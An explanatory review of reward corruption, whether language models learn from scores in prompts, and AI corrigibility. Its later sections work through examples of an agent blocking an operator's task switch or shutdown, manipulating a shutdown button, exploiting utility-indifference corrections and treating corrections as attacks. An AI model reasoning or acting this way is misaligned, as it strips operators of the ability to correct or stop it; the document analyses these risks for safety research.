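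### When no agent can recover the true reward

An agent needs such expectations because it cannot tell from the rewards alone that they are false. If an attacker could alter every reward instead of 40% of them, an arm with a true average of 0.9 whose rewards were all lowered by 0.5 would look exactly like an unaltered arm with an average of 0.4, no matter how many times the agent pulled each one.

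In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this point. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s may differ between states. For example, a house robot's sensor might short-circuit in the shower and show the maximum reward there, whatever the true reward is. They prove that if R and C could be any functions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have.

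The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x). The agent therefore observes

C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

which is exactly what it observes in the original world. Because it receives the same inputs, it behaves the same way in both.

Let G be the total true reward the agent expects to earn over t steps in the original world, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. In the mirror world, the same behaviour earns t − G, and the best possible total is t − m. The agent's regret in the two worlds is

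Original: M − G

Mirror: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These always add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The theorem follows from choosing the world in which M − m is largest.

Suppose an agent spends 100 steps in one of two rooms, and one room displays a reward of 1 while the other displays 0. An agent that always chooses the room displaying 1 has no regret if the display is accurate and a regret of 100 if it is reversed. An agent that chooses rooms at random has a regret of 50 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less than 50 in both. The proof covers policies that use their entire history of states, actions and observed rewards, so a longer context or a larger network would not help.

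AT-DPT's success is consistent with the theorem because its training rules out most of the possibilities the theorem allows. In training, the true average rewards lie between 0 and 1, at least 60% of the rewards are unpoisoned, and the attackers have a limited budget. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that AT-DPT approximates posterior sampling with a correction for the attack, but only if the poisoned rewards still contain enough information to identify the true averages.

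Limiting the amount of corruption is not always enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise its expected true reward, much like the evidence user described earlier. They construct a set of simple environments in which the agent can move freely between states, most states have fairly high rewards, and at most two states display false ones. If n is the number of states that could be affected, the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches

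1 − 1/n

This is 0.9 with ten such states, and an agent that maximises observed reward does just as badly. The evidence-using agent visits every state and settles on the one that seems best given its beliefs. In at least one of the possible environments, that state shows a false reward and its true reward is the lowest available. Returning to the state doesn't help, because it shows the same false reward on every visit. In the experiments with AT-DPT, by contrast, a poisoned arm shows its true reward on most pulls.

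This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose beliefs about corruption are roughly correct could still do well on average. But it means that treating reward as evidence is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, because the agent also needs a way to check that evidence.

One way to protect an agent from false rewards is to let it learn about a state's reward from other states. A robot that receives the maximum reward for standing in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether that reward is correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states give false reports, an agent can learn all the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports, the majority is right because at most q can be wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't meet this condition, because the agent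 observes a state's reward only from that state.

When no second source is available, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues analyse a quantilising agent, which explores every state, picks one at random from those whose displayed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. In environments where high rewards are common and the agent can stay wherever it likes, the best threshold limits its regret per step to

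1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states and q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06, and if 1% are corrupt it is 0.19. The method works because most of the states with high displayed rewards really are good, so a random choice among them will probably avoid the false ones. If high rewards are rare, the false ones may make up most of the states above the threshold, and choosing at random among them gives little protection.

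## Language models shown scores in their prompts

The transformer that learned to discount false rewards was trained on correct answers supplied by an oracle. Language models usually get no such training, and researchers disagree about whether they learn anything from the scores shown beside their earlier attempts in a prompt.

### Early tests with bandits and hidden labels

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, the model read a description of five buttons, saw its past presses and rewards, and chose the next button. The best button paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Only one of the many prompts they tried led to satisfactory exploration. It was given to GPT-4 and included a hint to explore, a summary of each button's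 average reward, and room to reason before answering. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button and never returned to it in more than 60% of runs.

GPT-4's behaviour in that failure resembled a greedy algorithm, which always presses the button with the highest average reward so far. If the best button fails on its first press, which happens 40% of the time, its average is 0, and a greedy algorithm never returns to it once another button has given a reward. Such an algorithm depends entirely on rewards but explores too little, so the failure doesn't mean GPT-4 ignored its rewards. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) lists two habits that an earlier study found in language models, greediness and frequency bias. Frequency bias, a tendency to choose whichever action is most common in the record, is closer to imitation.

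In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) separated the two influences by altering the feedback. Their models had to categorize customer messages without seeing the list of categories, and a program told them in words whether each answer was right. Each new prompt included a random tenth of the model's earlier answers. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of messages, with 77 and 150 categories.

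| What the prompt contained | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Earlier answers without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Earlier answers with inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Earlier answers with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only the correct earlier answers | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The model did 15 to 19 percentage points better when it saw its own answers with true feedback than when it saw them unscored, so it clearly used the feedback. But seeing the unscored answers also helped, and inverted feedback did little harm compared with no feedback. A model that fully followed the inverted feedback should have moved towards the wrong categories.

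The biggest gain came when a program deleted the wrong answers before the model saw them. The program used the reward to choose which answers to keep, so the model only had to imitate them. A model that only imitates can therefore look like an agent that learns from reward if its examples have been filtered.

Monea and colleagues also replaced the category names with meaningless codes. A name such as "calendar update" helps a model guess which messages belong in that category, but a code doesn't, so the models could learn the right answers only from feedback. They made no progress without it. With feedback, and with wrong answers filtered out, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8% to 27.6%.

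### Scores on arithmetic puzzles

Song and colleagues, in *Reward Is Enough*, make the strongest case that language models learn from scores. One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote each solution in steps, and a separate call to GPT-4.1 scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. Each new prompt contained all the earlier solutions and their scores, with an instruction that alternated between trying something completely different and aiming for higher rewards.

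One of the paper's example prompts shows how these scores could help. The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model added 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracted 13 to get 6, then added 4 to get 10. The first two steps scored 3 and the last scored 0. A model that uses the scores can keep the first two steps and multiply 6 by 4 instead to get 24.

After 50 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles. When it chose for itself between exploring and aiming for reward, it solved 84%. Best-of-N, which takes the best of many independent attempts, reached 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes criticism of its own work, reached 47% and 44%.

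These figures are running maximums, so a puzzle counts as solved if any attempt so far has solved it. Best-of-N benefits from the same rule, but its attempts are less varied. GPT-4.1 solved about 6% of puzzles in a single try. If it had the same 6% chance on every puzzle, 50 independent tries would solve 95%. The 50 tries actually solved only 49%, so the model must have had almost no chance of solving many of the puzzles by repeated sampling. Showing the model its old attempts and asking for a different one could help with those puzzles even without scores.

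Song and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the scores and always asking the model for a different answer. This did significantly worse than the full method, even when measured by the best score so far. Performance also fell when they kept the scores but set them all to 0. The paper presents both results as curves, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

The team also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, for signs that the model processes the scores. Attention heads determine how much the network draws on each earlier part of its input. In each of 100 prompts, the team gave five responses random scores of 1 or 10 and measured how strongly each head attended to each response. The attention of 597 heads, or 29.1%, correlated significantly with the score, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among those 597 heads, 249 attended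 more to high-scoring responses and 348 to low-scoring ones.

Because the scores were random, differences in response quality can't explain the pattern, so the number itself does affect the heads' attention. However, with 500 measurements per test, a correlation of about 0.09 would count as significant, even though the score would then explain less than 1% of the variation in attention. The analysis also doesn't show that these heads changed what the model wrote.

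### Flipping, randomising and omitting the scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (also circulated as *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*) that scores matter little. They used two sets of programming problems, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player carries out science experiments. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the main experiments and stated limitations refer to these three. A program's score is the share of tests it passes, and ScienceWorld awards up to 100 points for progress.

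The models attempted each task repeatedly, with a growing record of their attempts. The team compared true scores with flipped scores, random scores and no scores. Performance improved by almost the same amount in every condition. The next table gives the average advantage of true scores in the final attempt, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Compared with random scores | Compared with no scores |
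|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, points | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |
| MBPP+, percentage points | +2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| HumanEval+, percentage points | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals include effects large enough to matter in practice. In *Reward Is Enough*, for example, the running maximum of the total in ScienceWorld averaged 88 for the paper's method and 83 for Self-Refine. An advantage of that size is well within the intervals here. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out a small benefit, but argue that even the intervals' upper limits are small compared with the total improvement.

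In another experiment they held the attempts fixed and changed only the scores, so that differences couldn't build up as the record grew. Of 360 combinations of task and model, the model didn't improve in 213 and improved regardless of the scores in 133. The improvement depended on true scores in only 14.

The sorting rule makes the reward-sensitive group small. A combination counted as reward-sensitive only if the model did strictly better with true scores than with either kind of false score, so every tie went into the reward-agnostic group. If scores had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would still come first among the three conditions about a third of the time, and about 49 of the 147 improving combinations would look reward-sensitive by chance. The actual count was 14, far fewer than that, so ties were probably common.

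A tie might mean that the scores had no effect, or that the task couldn't reveal a difference. For example, if a model writes a fully correct program in every condition, all three results will be equal. Kwon and colleagues also applied the same categories to the experiment with a growing record, averaging over three runs, and found that half of the improvement cases on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. But averaging makes ties rarer, and chance alone could produce a share not far below half. Both the 14 cases and this half are therefore poor estimates of how often scores matter.

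### What the models repeat

Kwon and colleagues also measured how an attempt in the record affects the chance that the model writes it again. For an attempt τ of length |τ| tokens (words or pieces of words), the measure is

ΔLOO = [log P(τ | record with τ) − log P(τ | record without τ)] / |τ|

where P is the model's probability of writing τ in full. A value of 0.416 means that showing the attempt makes each of its tokens about 52% more probable on average. A value of 0.058 corresponds to 6%. These are changes in log-probability per token, so 0.058 doesn't mean a 5.8-point change in the chance of repeating the attempt.

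The table gives this measure for the worst and best attempts in the record, along with how often the model repeated each one exactly.

| Record | ΔLOO, worst | ΔLOO, best | Worst repeated | Best repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's score flipped | 0.474 | 0.146 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
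| True scores, model reasons first | 0.434 | 0.162 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

As learning from reward would predict, a low score makes the worst attempt less likely to reappear, and a false high score makes it more likely. But showing the worst attempt without a score raises the measure of reappearance by 0.416, and adding a score, true or flipped, changes it by at most 0.058, or 14% as much. This comparison is the main evidence for the paper's claim that imitation dominates.

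Other comparisons in the same table support the claim less strongly. Changing a true score to a false one shifts the measure for the worst attempt by 0.114, which is 27% of the effect of showing that attempt. Showing the best attempt without a score raises exact repetition from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its true score raises it to 3.0%, so adding the score has a larger effect than showing the attempt alone. These rates are all low, and the main text gives somewhat different rates for flipped scores than the appendix, so small differences are weak evidence.

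The last row may be the most important. When the model wrote a short thought before answering, it repeated the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst. Reasoning may have helped the model use the scores, but it may also have helped the model recognise good code without them. Testing the second possibility would require the same experiment with reasoning but no scores.

An attempt's position in the record, and whether the model saw a record at all, had larger effects than the scores. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%. The model repeated some attempt from the record 30.5% of the time, and setting every score to 0 lowered this only to about 27%. Telling the model to try something different barely lowered it. Without the record, the model produced one of the same attempts 16.3% of the time.

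But moving the worst attempt to the end raised the rate at which the model copied it only from 2.5% to 3.2%. A model that copied whatever came last should have copied bad attempts as readily as good ones. A likely reason it didn't is that a capable model is already more likely to write good code, and showing it good code again strengthens that tendency.

Performance also seemed to depend more on whether the attempts were relevant than on whether they were correct. On MBPP, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.245 with a record of real attempts and 0.251 with a record that spliced together lines from different attempts, although most of the spliced programs no longer ran. Attempts at a different problem lowered the average to 0.122. In ScienceWorld, attempts at other tasks did about as well as the model's own accumulated history, perhaps because the tasks share many actions.

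### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams found that language models respond to scores, but they disagree about how much the scores contribute to improvement. Their experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and open models such as Qwen3-32B | Six models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 mini |
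| Tasks | Arithmetic puzzles, stories, ScienceWorld, competition mathematics | Programming and ScienceWorld |
| Scores in the record | For each step, where available | One total for each attempt |
| Main way of removing reward | Every score set to 0 | Scores omitted |
| Reported result | Often the best attempt so far | Usually the latest attempt |

A score of 0 is evidence of failure, as it is in a bandit, so setting every score to 0 in the Game of 24 gives the model false evidence that even its good steps were hopeless. Kwon and colleagues' replay experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. The model repeated the best attempt 1.7% of the time when every score was set to 0, compared with 3.0% when it saw the true scores. False information could therefore explain some of the drop that Song and colleagues found with zero scores, though their test with no scores avoids this problem.

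Scores for individual steps are also more useful than a single total. If the failed solution with 4, 9, 10 and 13 received only a total of 6, the model would not know which step to change. Both teams used ScienceWorld, but Song and colleagues placed rewards after the actions that earned them, while Kwon and colleagues gave each past episode's total.

The wording of the score may matter too. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four labels from "failure" to "success", flipping the labels noticeably lowered performance, but flipping the numbers had not. Monea and colleagues also gave feedback in words. The general instructions are a less likely explanation, since the effect of scores stayed small even when the prompt included instructions to explore, exploit or reason about rewards.

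The largest difference is probably how much new information the models could get from the score. A programming prompt states the problem, and a capable model can often tell whether an earlier solution looks right. When it can, the score adds little, as it does for an agent in a room where a lamp reveals the goal.

Song and colleagues tried to remove such clues by giving GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asking it to write their abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version, and it was the model's only source of information about the real abstract. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, while the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds of seeing its scores. But the score doesn't penalise extra words, so the model could also have raised it by writing longer abstracts. That would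 still be a response to the score, but it wouldn't show that the model had worked out what the papers were about.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their study. They tested no models with more than 100 billion parameters and none trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. They studied raw records of attempts and left out methods that turn experience into written lessons. They also did not fully examine cases in which the scores conflict with what the model already tends to do, where its reliance on the scores would be easiest to see.

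### Training language models to learn across attempts

Several teams have since trained language models on the kind of repeated attempts that these prompts rely on. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong and tried again. The outer loop credits an early attempt for its own reward and for what follows:

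G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) g⁽ᵐ⁾

where g⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward from attempt n, and γ is 0.6 by default. A failed first attempt that leads to success on the second therefore earns a credit of 0.6. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

These gains show that the model learned to use its earlier attempts, but it may not have used their rewards. The trial ends as soon as the model succeeds, so a second attempt can begin only after a failure. The model can therefore infer that it failed without reading a score.

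The same problem affects *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, in which Lin, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five games and tested it on two new ones. The outer loop counted successes across three attempts, and the table gives the success rate on the third.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
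| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| Training across attempts | 55% | 59% |

The model receives structured feedback on every guess in Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and sees nearby walls and paths in the maze. These observations can guide its next attempt without a reward. The trained model also explored more new squares after failing than the original model did, averaging 4.69 compared with 1.64 on the second attempt. It had learned to do something other than repeat its record, which was difficult for the models in the replay experiments. Testing whether it relied on its scores would require hiding or falsifying them while leaving the observations unchanged.

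Bandits are a cleaner test because a model can learn which arm is best only from the rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the regret of Gemma2 2B, a small language model, on bandits with 5, 10 and 20 arms. On a film-recommendation task, the untrained model barely matched random choice, while the trained one did about as well as Upper Confidence Bound. The simple bandits are better evidence that training improved the model's use of rewards, because a model could do well on the film task partly by learning which films people usually like.

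The training method affects what a model is encouraged to learn. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count only the final episode's reward in training, so earlier rewards help the model only as information, as in E-RL². *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) instead describes training a model to predict actions from histories of many tasks. As with Algorithm Distillation, this encourages the model to use rewards only if they improve its predictions.

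### Insensitivity to scores and standing goals

A language model that behaves the same way after someone flips its scores does not necessarily have a standing goal. An agent with a standing goal should also be unaffected when someone changes the attempts in its record, but the models that Kwon and colleagues tested were strongly affected. They repeated attempts they had seen, responded to the order of the record, and did much worse at programming when the examples came from another problem. Their behavior fits imitation combined with habits from earlier training.

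The prompt also states the task. If a model is asked for a working program and shown a correct solution with a score of 0, it has good reason to trust the request and its own knowledge of programming over the score. An evidence user could do this and seem to have a fixed desire to write correct code, yet it might behave completely differently if asked for something else.

A stronger test would use a task that the model could work out only from the scores. Suppose a model chooses between two meaningless codes, and its record contains eight choices of code A, each scored 0, and two of code B, each scored 1. An imitator would usually choose A, while an evidence user or a signal maximiser would choose B. A model with a standing preference would choose the same code as it did with an empty record. The experimenter could then swap the scores, and separately swap the number of times each code appears,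 to see which change alters the model's choice.

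## Whether an agent that follows its signal is easier to correct or shut down

The walker that had earned reward only for walking forward did not learn to walk backward when its reward changed, so its makers would have had to retrain it. An agent that pursued whatever reward it read might seem much easier to correct. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They list four minimum requirements. The system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

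### The argument from having nothing to defend

Soares and colleagues explain resistance to correction by the agent's goals. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers want to replace U with another, U*. The agent judges the change by U and will usually find it bad, because a future agent that maximises U* will do less for U. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it U* from the start.

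If fixed goals cause resistance, an agent without one should have no reason to resist correction. Its weights would hold only the skill of finding out what currently earns reward and doing it. An operator who noticed a mistake could change the reward and see different behaviour within a few steps, much as Gwern's recurrent network switches arms after about five failures. This would work even for mistakes nobody foresaw during training. The argument is a reconstruction, not a particular author's position, but it fits Soares and colleagues' diagnosis.

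This argument is incomplete, however. A signal maximiser has no preference between tasks, but it tries to maximise all the reward it will read, including reward it reads after the change.

### A switch at step 50

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step on a task that lasts 100 steps. At step 50, the operator will switch it to a task that gives 0.5 per step. The agent knows this and can block the switch, but doing so reduces its total reward by 5. It expects a total of 50 + 25 = 75 if it permits the switch and 100 − 5 = 95 if it blocks it, so an agent that maximises its signal blocks the switch.

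The table covers different operator actions at step 50. It also includes an agent whose standing goal is to do the original task. This agent values each step of that task at 1 and everything else at 0.

| Operator's action at step 50 | Signal maximiser, if it permits this | Standing goal, if it permits this | Either agent, if it blocks this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a task paying 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 95 |
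| Switch to a task paying 1 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Switch to a task paying 2 | 150 | 50 | 95 |
| Shut the agent down | 50 | 50 | 95 |

The agent with the standing goal blocks every change, even when the reward is raised. The signal maximiser allows a switch to any task that gives a reward of at least 0.9 per step. The hopeful argument therefore holds for corrections that leave the agent's reward roughly the same. It fails for shutdown, because the signal maximiser would lose as much as the agent with the standing goal.

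The agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, then even just before step 50 it expects to lose slightly less than 5 in reward from the switch to the lower-reward task, so blocking the switch is no longer worthwhile. It would still block a shutdown at that point, because it would lose nearly 10. If it could block the shutdown only at the very first step, the discounted loss would be about 0.05, and it would let the shutdown happen.

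Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their agent has one utility function for when nobody presses a button and another for when somebody does. It acts once, observes whether the button has been pressed, and acts again. Let V be what it expects if it interferes and the button stays unpressed, χ the cost of interfering, p the probability that the button would have stayed unpressed anyway, and δ the amount by which interfering raises that probability. The agent interferes if its payoff after a press is below

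V − pχ/δ

In the example, V is 95 and χ is 5. If the operator is certain to make the switch, p is 0 and the threshold is 95. If the operator would make the switch only 80% of the time, and interfering always prevents it, the threshold is 95 − 0.2 × 5/0.8 = 93.75.

A second theorem covers the opposite mistake. If the reward after a press is too high, the agent will give up some reward to have the button pressed. In the third row of the table, the signal maximiser would give up as much as 50 to make sure that the switch happened. Soares and colleagues warn that if such an agent cannot reach its own shutdown button, it might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

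### What an evidence user would do

An evidence user's choice depends on how it interprets the switch. If it learned in training that tasks sometimes change, and that each task's reward counts in full while that task lasts, then its calculation uses the same numbers as the signal maximiser's. The switch lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5 per step, and the agent can avoid that loss by blocking the switch.

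It may instead treat the switch as information that the old task no longer needs doing. Let q be the probability it gives to the operator being right about this. If the operator is right, the old task is now worth 0 per step and the new one 0.5. If the operator is wrong, the old task is still worth 1 and the new one is worth nothing. The agent then expects

Permit: 50 + 25q

Block: 95 − 50q

and it permits the switch if q is above 0.6. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If continuing would be worth −1 per step when the operator is right to stop it, and 1 per step when the operator is wrong, the agent permits shutdown whenever q is above 0.45. This evidence user accepts correction for a good reason, which is that the operator probably knows something it doesn't.

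Soares and colleagues argue that this kind of uncertainty is not enough. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but unsure what produces it. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off before it could drug them. People can change its conclusions by giving it evidence, but not its rule for interpreting that evidence.

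Meta-training puts that rule in an in-context agent's weights. The transformer trained against reward-poisoning attackers, for example, learned that a suspiciously low reward on a good arm was probably false. If an operator lowered that arm's reward to steer the agent away from it, the agent might well treat the correction as an attack. Training an agent to resist false rewards can therefore also make it harder to correct.

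### When training would teach an agent to resist

These sums do not prove that a trained network would block a switch, because a network need not plan ahead or calculate expected totals. Reinforcement learning directly teaches an agent to resist switches only if switches happen during training, the agent can influence them, and the outer loop credits the reward the agent keeps by preventing them. Most of the agents in the experiments on in-context learning could not affect when their tasks ended or changed, so they got no practice at preventing switches during training.

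Even when all three conditions hold, the incentive may be weak. If 1% of training trials contained a preventable switch like the one above, an agent that always blocked it would gain only 0.2 reward per trial on average, out of roughly 100. A designer could also remove the incentive by scoring the steps before and after a switch separately, so that actions before step 50 get no credit for later rewards. Blocking the switch would then only lower the agent's score, by 5.

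An agent could still resist shutdown without having practised it. If it learned to remove other obstacles to its work, it might treat an off switch the same way. Language models are also trained on many texts about machines being turned off, and an agent that can plan could use that knowledge to pursue an aim it learned elsewhere.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Since the signal maximiser resists only when it loses reward, an obvious remedy is to make up the loss. This approach is called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out what it should achieve when a switch changes an AI from one goal to another: the AI should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to cause or prevent its use. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent receives a correction after the button is pressed, equal to

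f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where U_N is the utility function for normal operation, U_S is the one for after a press, and a is the agent's first action. In the example, the correction is 100 − 75 = 25 for the switch to the lower-paid task and 100 − 50 = 50 for shutdown. The agent then expects 100 whether or not the operator intervenes, so it has no reason to pay 5 to prevent it.

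They show that this agent will not accept even the smallest loss to influence the button in the simple cases above. But it also will not accept any loss to keep the button useful. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command, since the correction compensates it either way. It therefore fails the fourth requirement for corrigibility.

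The agent can also exploit the correction. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the value "if not pressed" rises to 10. The correction gives the agent that amount after tails as well, so it now expects 10.

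With an in-context agent, the designer must also choose where to add the correction. If the designer adds it to the reward input, an agent that treats that input as evidence may take it as a sign that the action just before the switch was good. If the designer adds it only to the credited reward, the agent's record stays accurate, but the agent learns indifference only to the particular losses it met in training. After training, the designer has no credited reward left to adjust for a task with different rewards.

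### Interruptions that leave no lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the narrower problem of how to interrupt an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

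Their solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, they move this estimate towards one of these targets:

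Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, actual next action)

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, as long as the agent still gets to try every action often enough. Its updates use the best available next action, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because its updates use the action the agent actually took, so interruptions affect its estimates. A small change fixes this by having the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy in place of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable agent must resist interruption.

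These results don't carry over easily to in-context agents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible, and RL² usually relies on methods of this kind in its outer loop. If that loop scores actions by the rewards that actually followed, interruptions will lower the scores of the actions that led to them, much as in Sarsa. Even with its weights frozen, an agent that reads a reward of 0 after each rainy trip could learn within its context that outdoor work earns little reward. Orseau and Armstrong note that removing interrupted histories is also likely to bias what an agent learns, so deleting the interrupted trips from its record isn't a simple fix.

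Another difficulty is that the agent knows about the switch at step 50 in advance. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to prepare for them, by finishing or securing its current work, without resisting them. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, but operators usually change a reward because it was wrong.

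### How quickly an agent abandons old evidence

An agent that doesn't resist a change of reward may still be slow to act on it, because its context contains a record of what used to work, which is now misleading. Run and Ding use the term "context inertia" for when an agent observes new rewards but changes its behaviour late because older evidence outweighs them. They suggest checking whether the training data included useful evidence that later became invalid, and whether training rewarded the model for changing its behaviour when that happened.

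How quickly an agent responds to a changed reward can depend heavily on whether it expects changes. Suppose one arm of a bandit pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An agent has pulled the good arm 50 times, with 45 successes and 5 failures, when the operator swaps the arms without telling it. An ideal statistician who assumes that the arms never change needs to see 40 more failures than successes before the two arms look equally good. This takes about 50 pulls, because the old arm still pays occasionally. A statistician who expects a 2% chance of a swap after each pull changes arms after two failures in a row. In a 100-step task, the first statistician would spend nearly all of the remaining 50 steps on the wrong arm.

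The transformer architecture doesn't prevent an agent from adapting quickly when rewards change. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible growth rate of regret in bandits with changing rewards. When the total change in rewards is bounded, this regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3) over T steps, so the average loss per step shrinks. LinUCB, which assumes fixed rewards, can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

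Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on records of Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must find a goal without falling into holes. Within each record, the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes. They report that the trained model favoured recent experience over outdated experience and adapted quickly. However, because the whole map changed, the model could notice the change from its movements. An agent would have less evidence of a change if an operator altered only the reward.

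Results from other language models are mixed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, on a two-armed bandit whose better arm changed at trial 50. The paper reports that Centaur's response to the change was weak and highly variable, and that in some runs it did not adapt at all, although its training data included a task with several reversals. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), some language-model sessions recovered from an unannounced switch after a single error, while others improved slowly. The researchers sorted the sessions by their accuracy just after that error, which itself produces part of the contrast between the groups, but both patterns did occur.

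*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studied a related problem with tools instead of rewards. Four language-model agents handled scheduling requests using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the reliable group changed without warning. In a second condition, the prompt told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The table gives the share of turns in which an agent called none of the reliable tools, counting only turns when the reliable group was working for the first time in the session.

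| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

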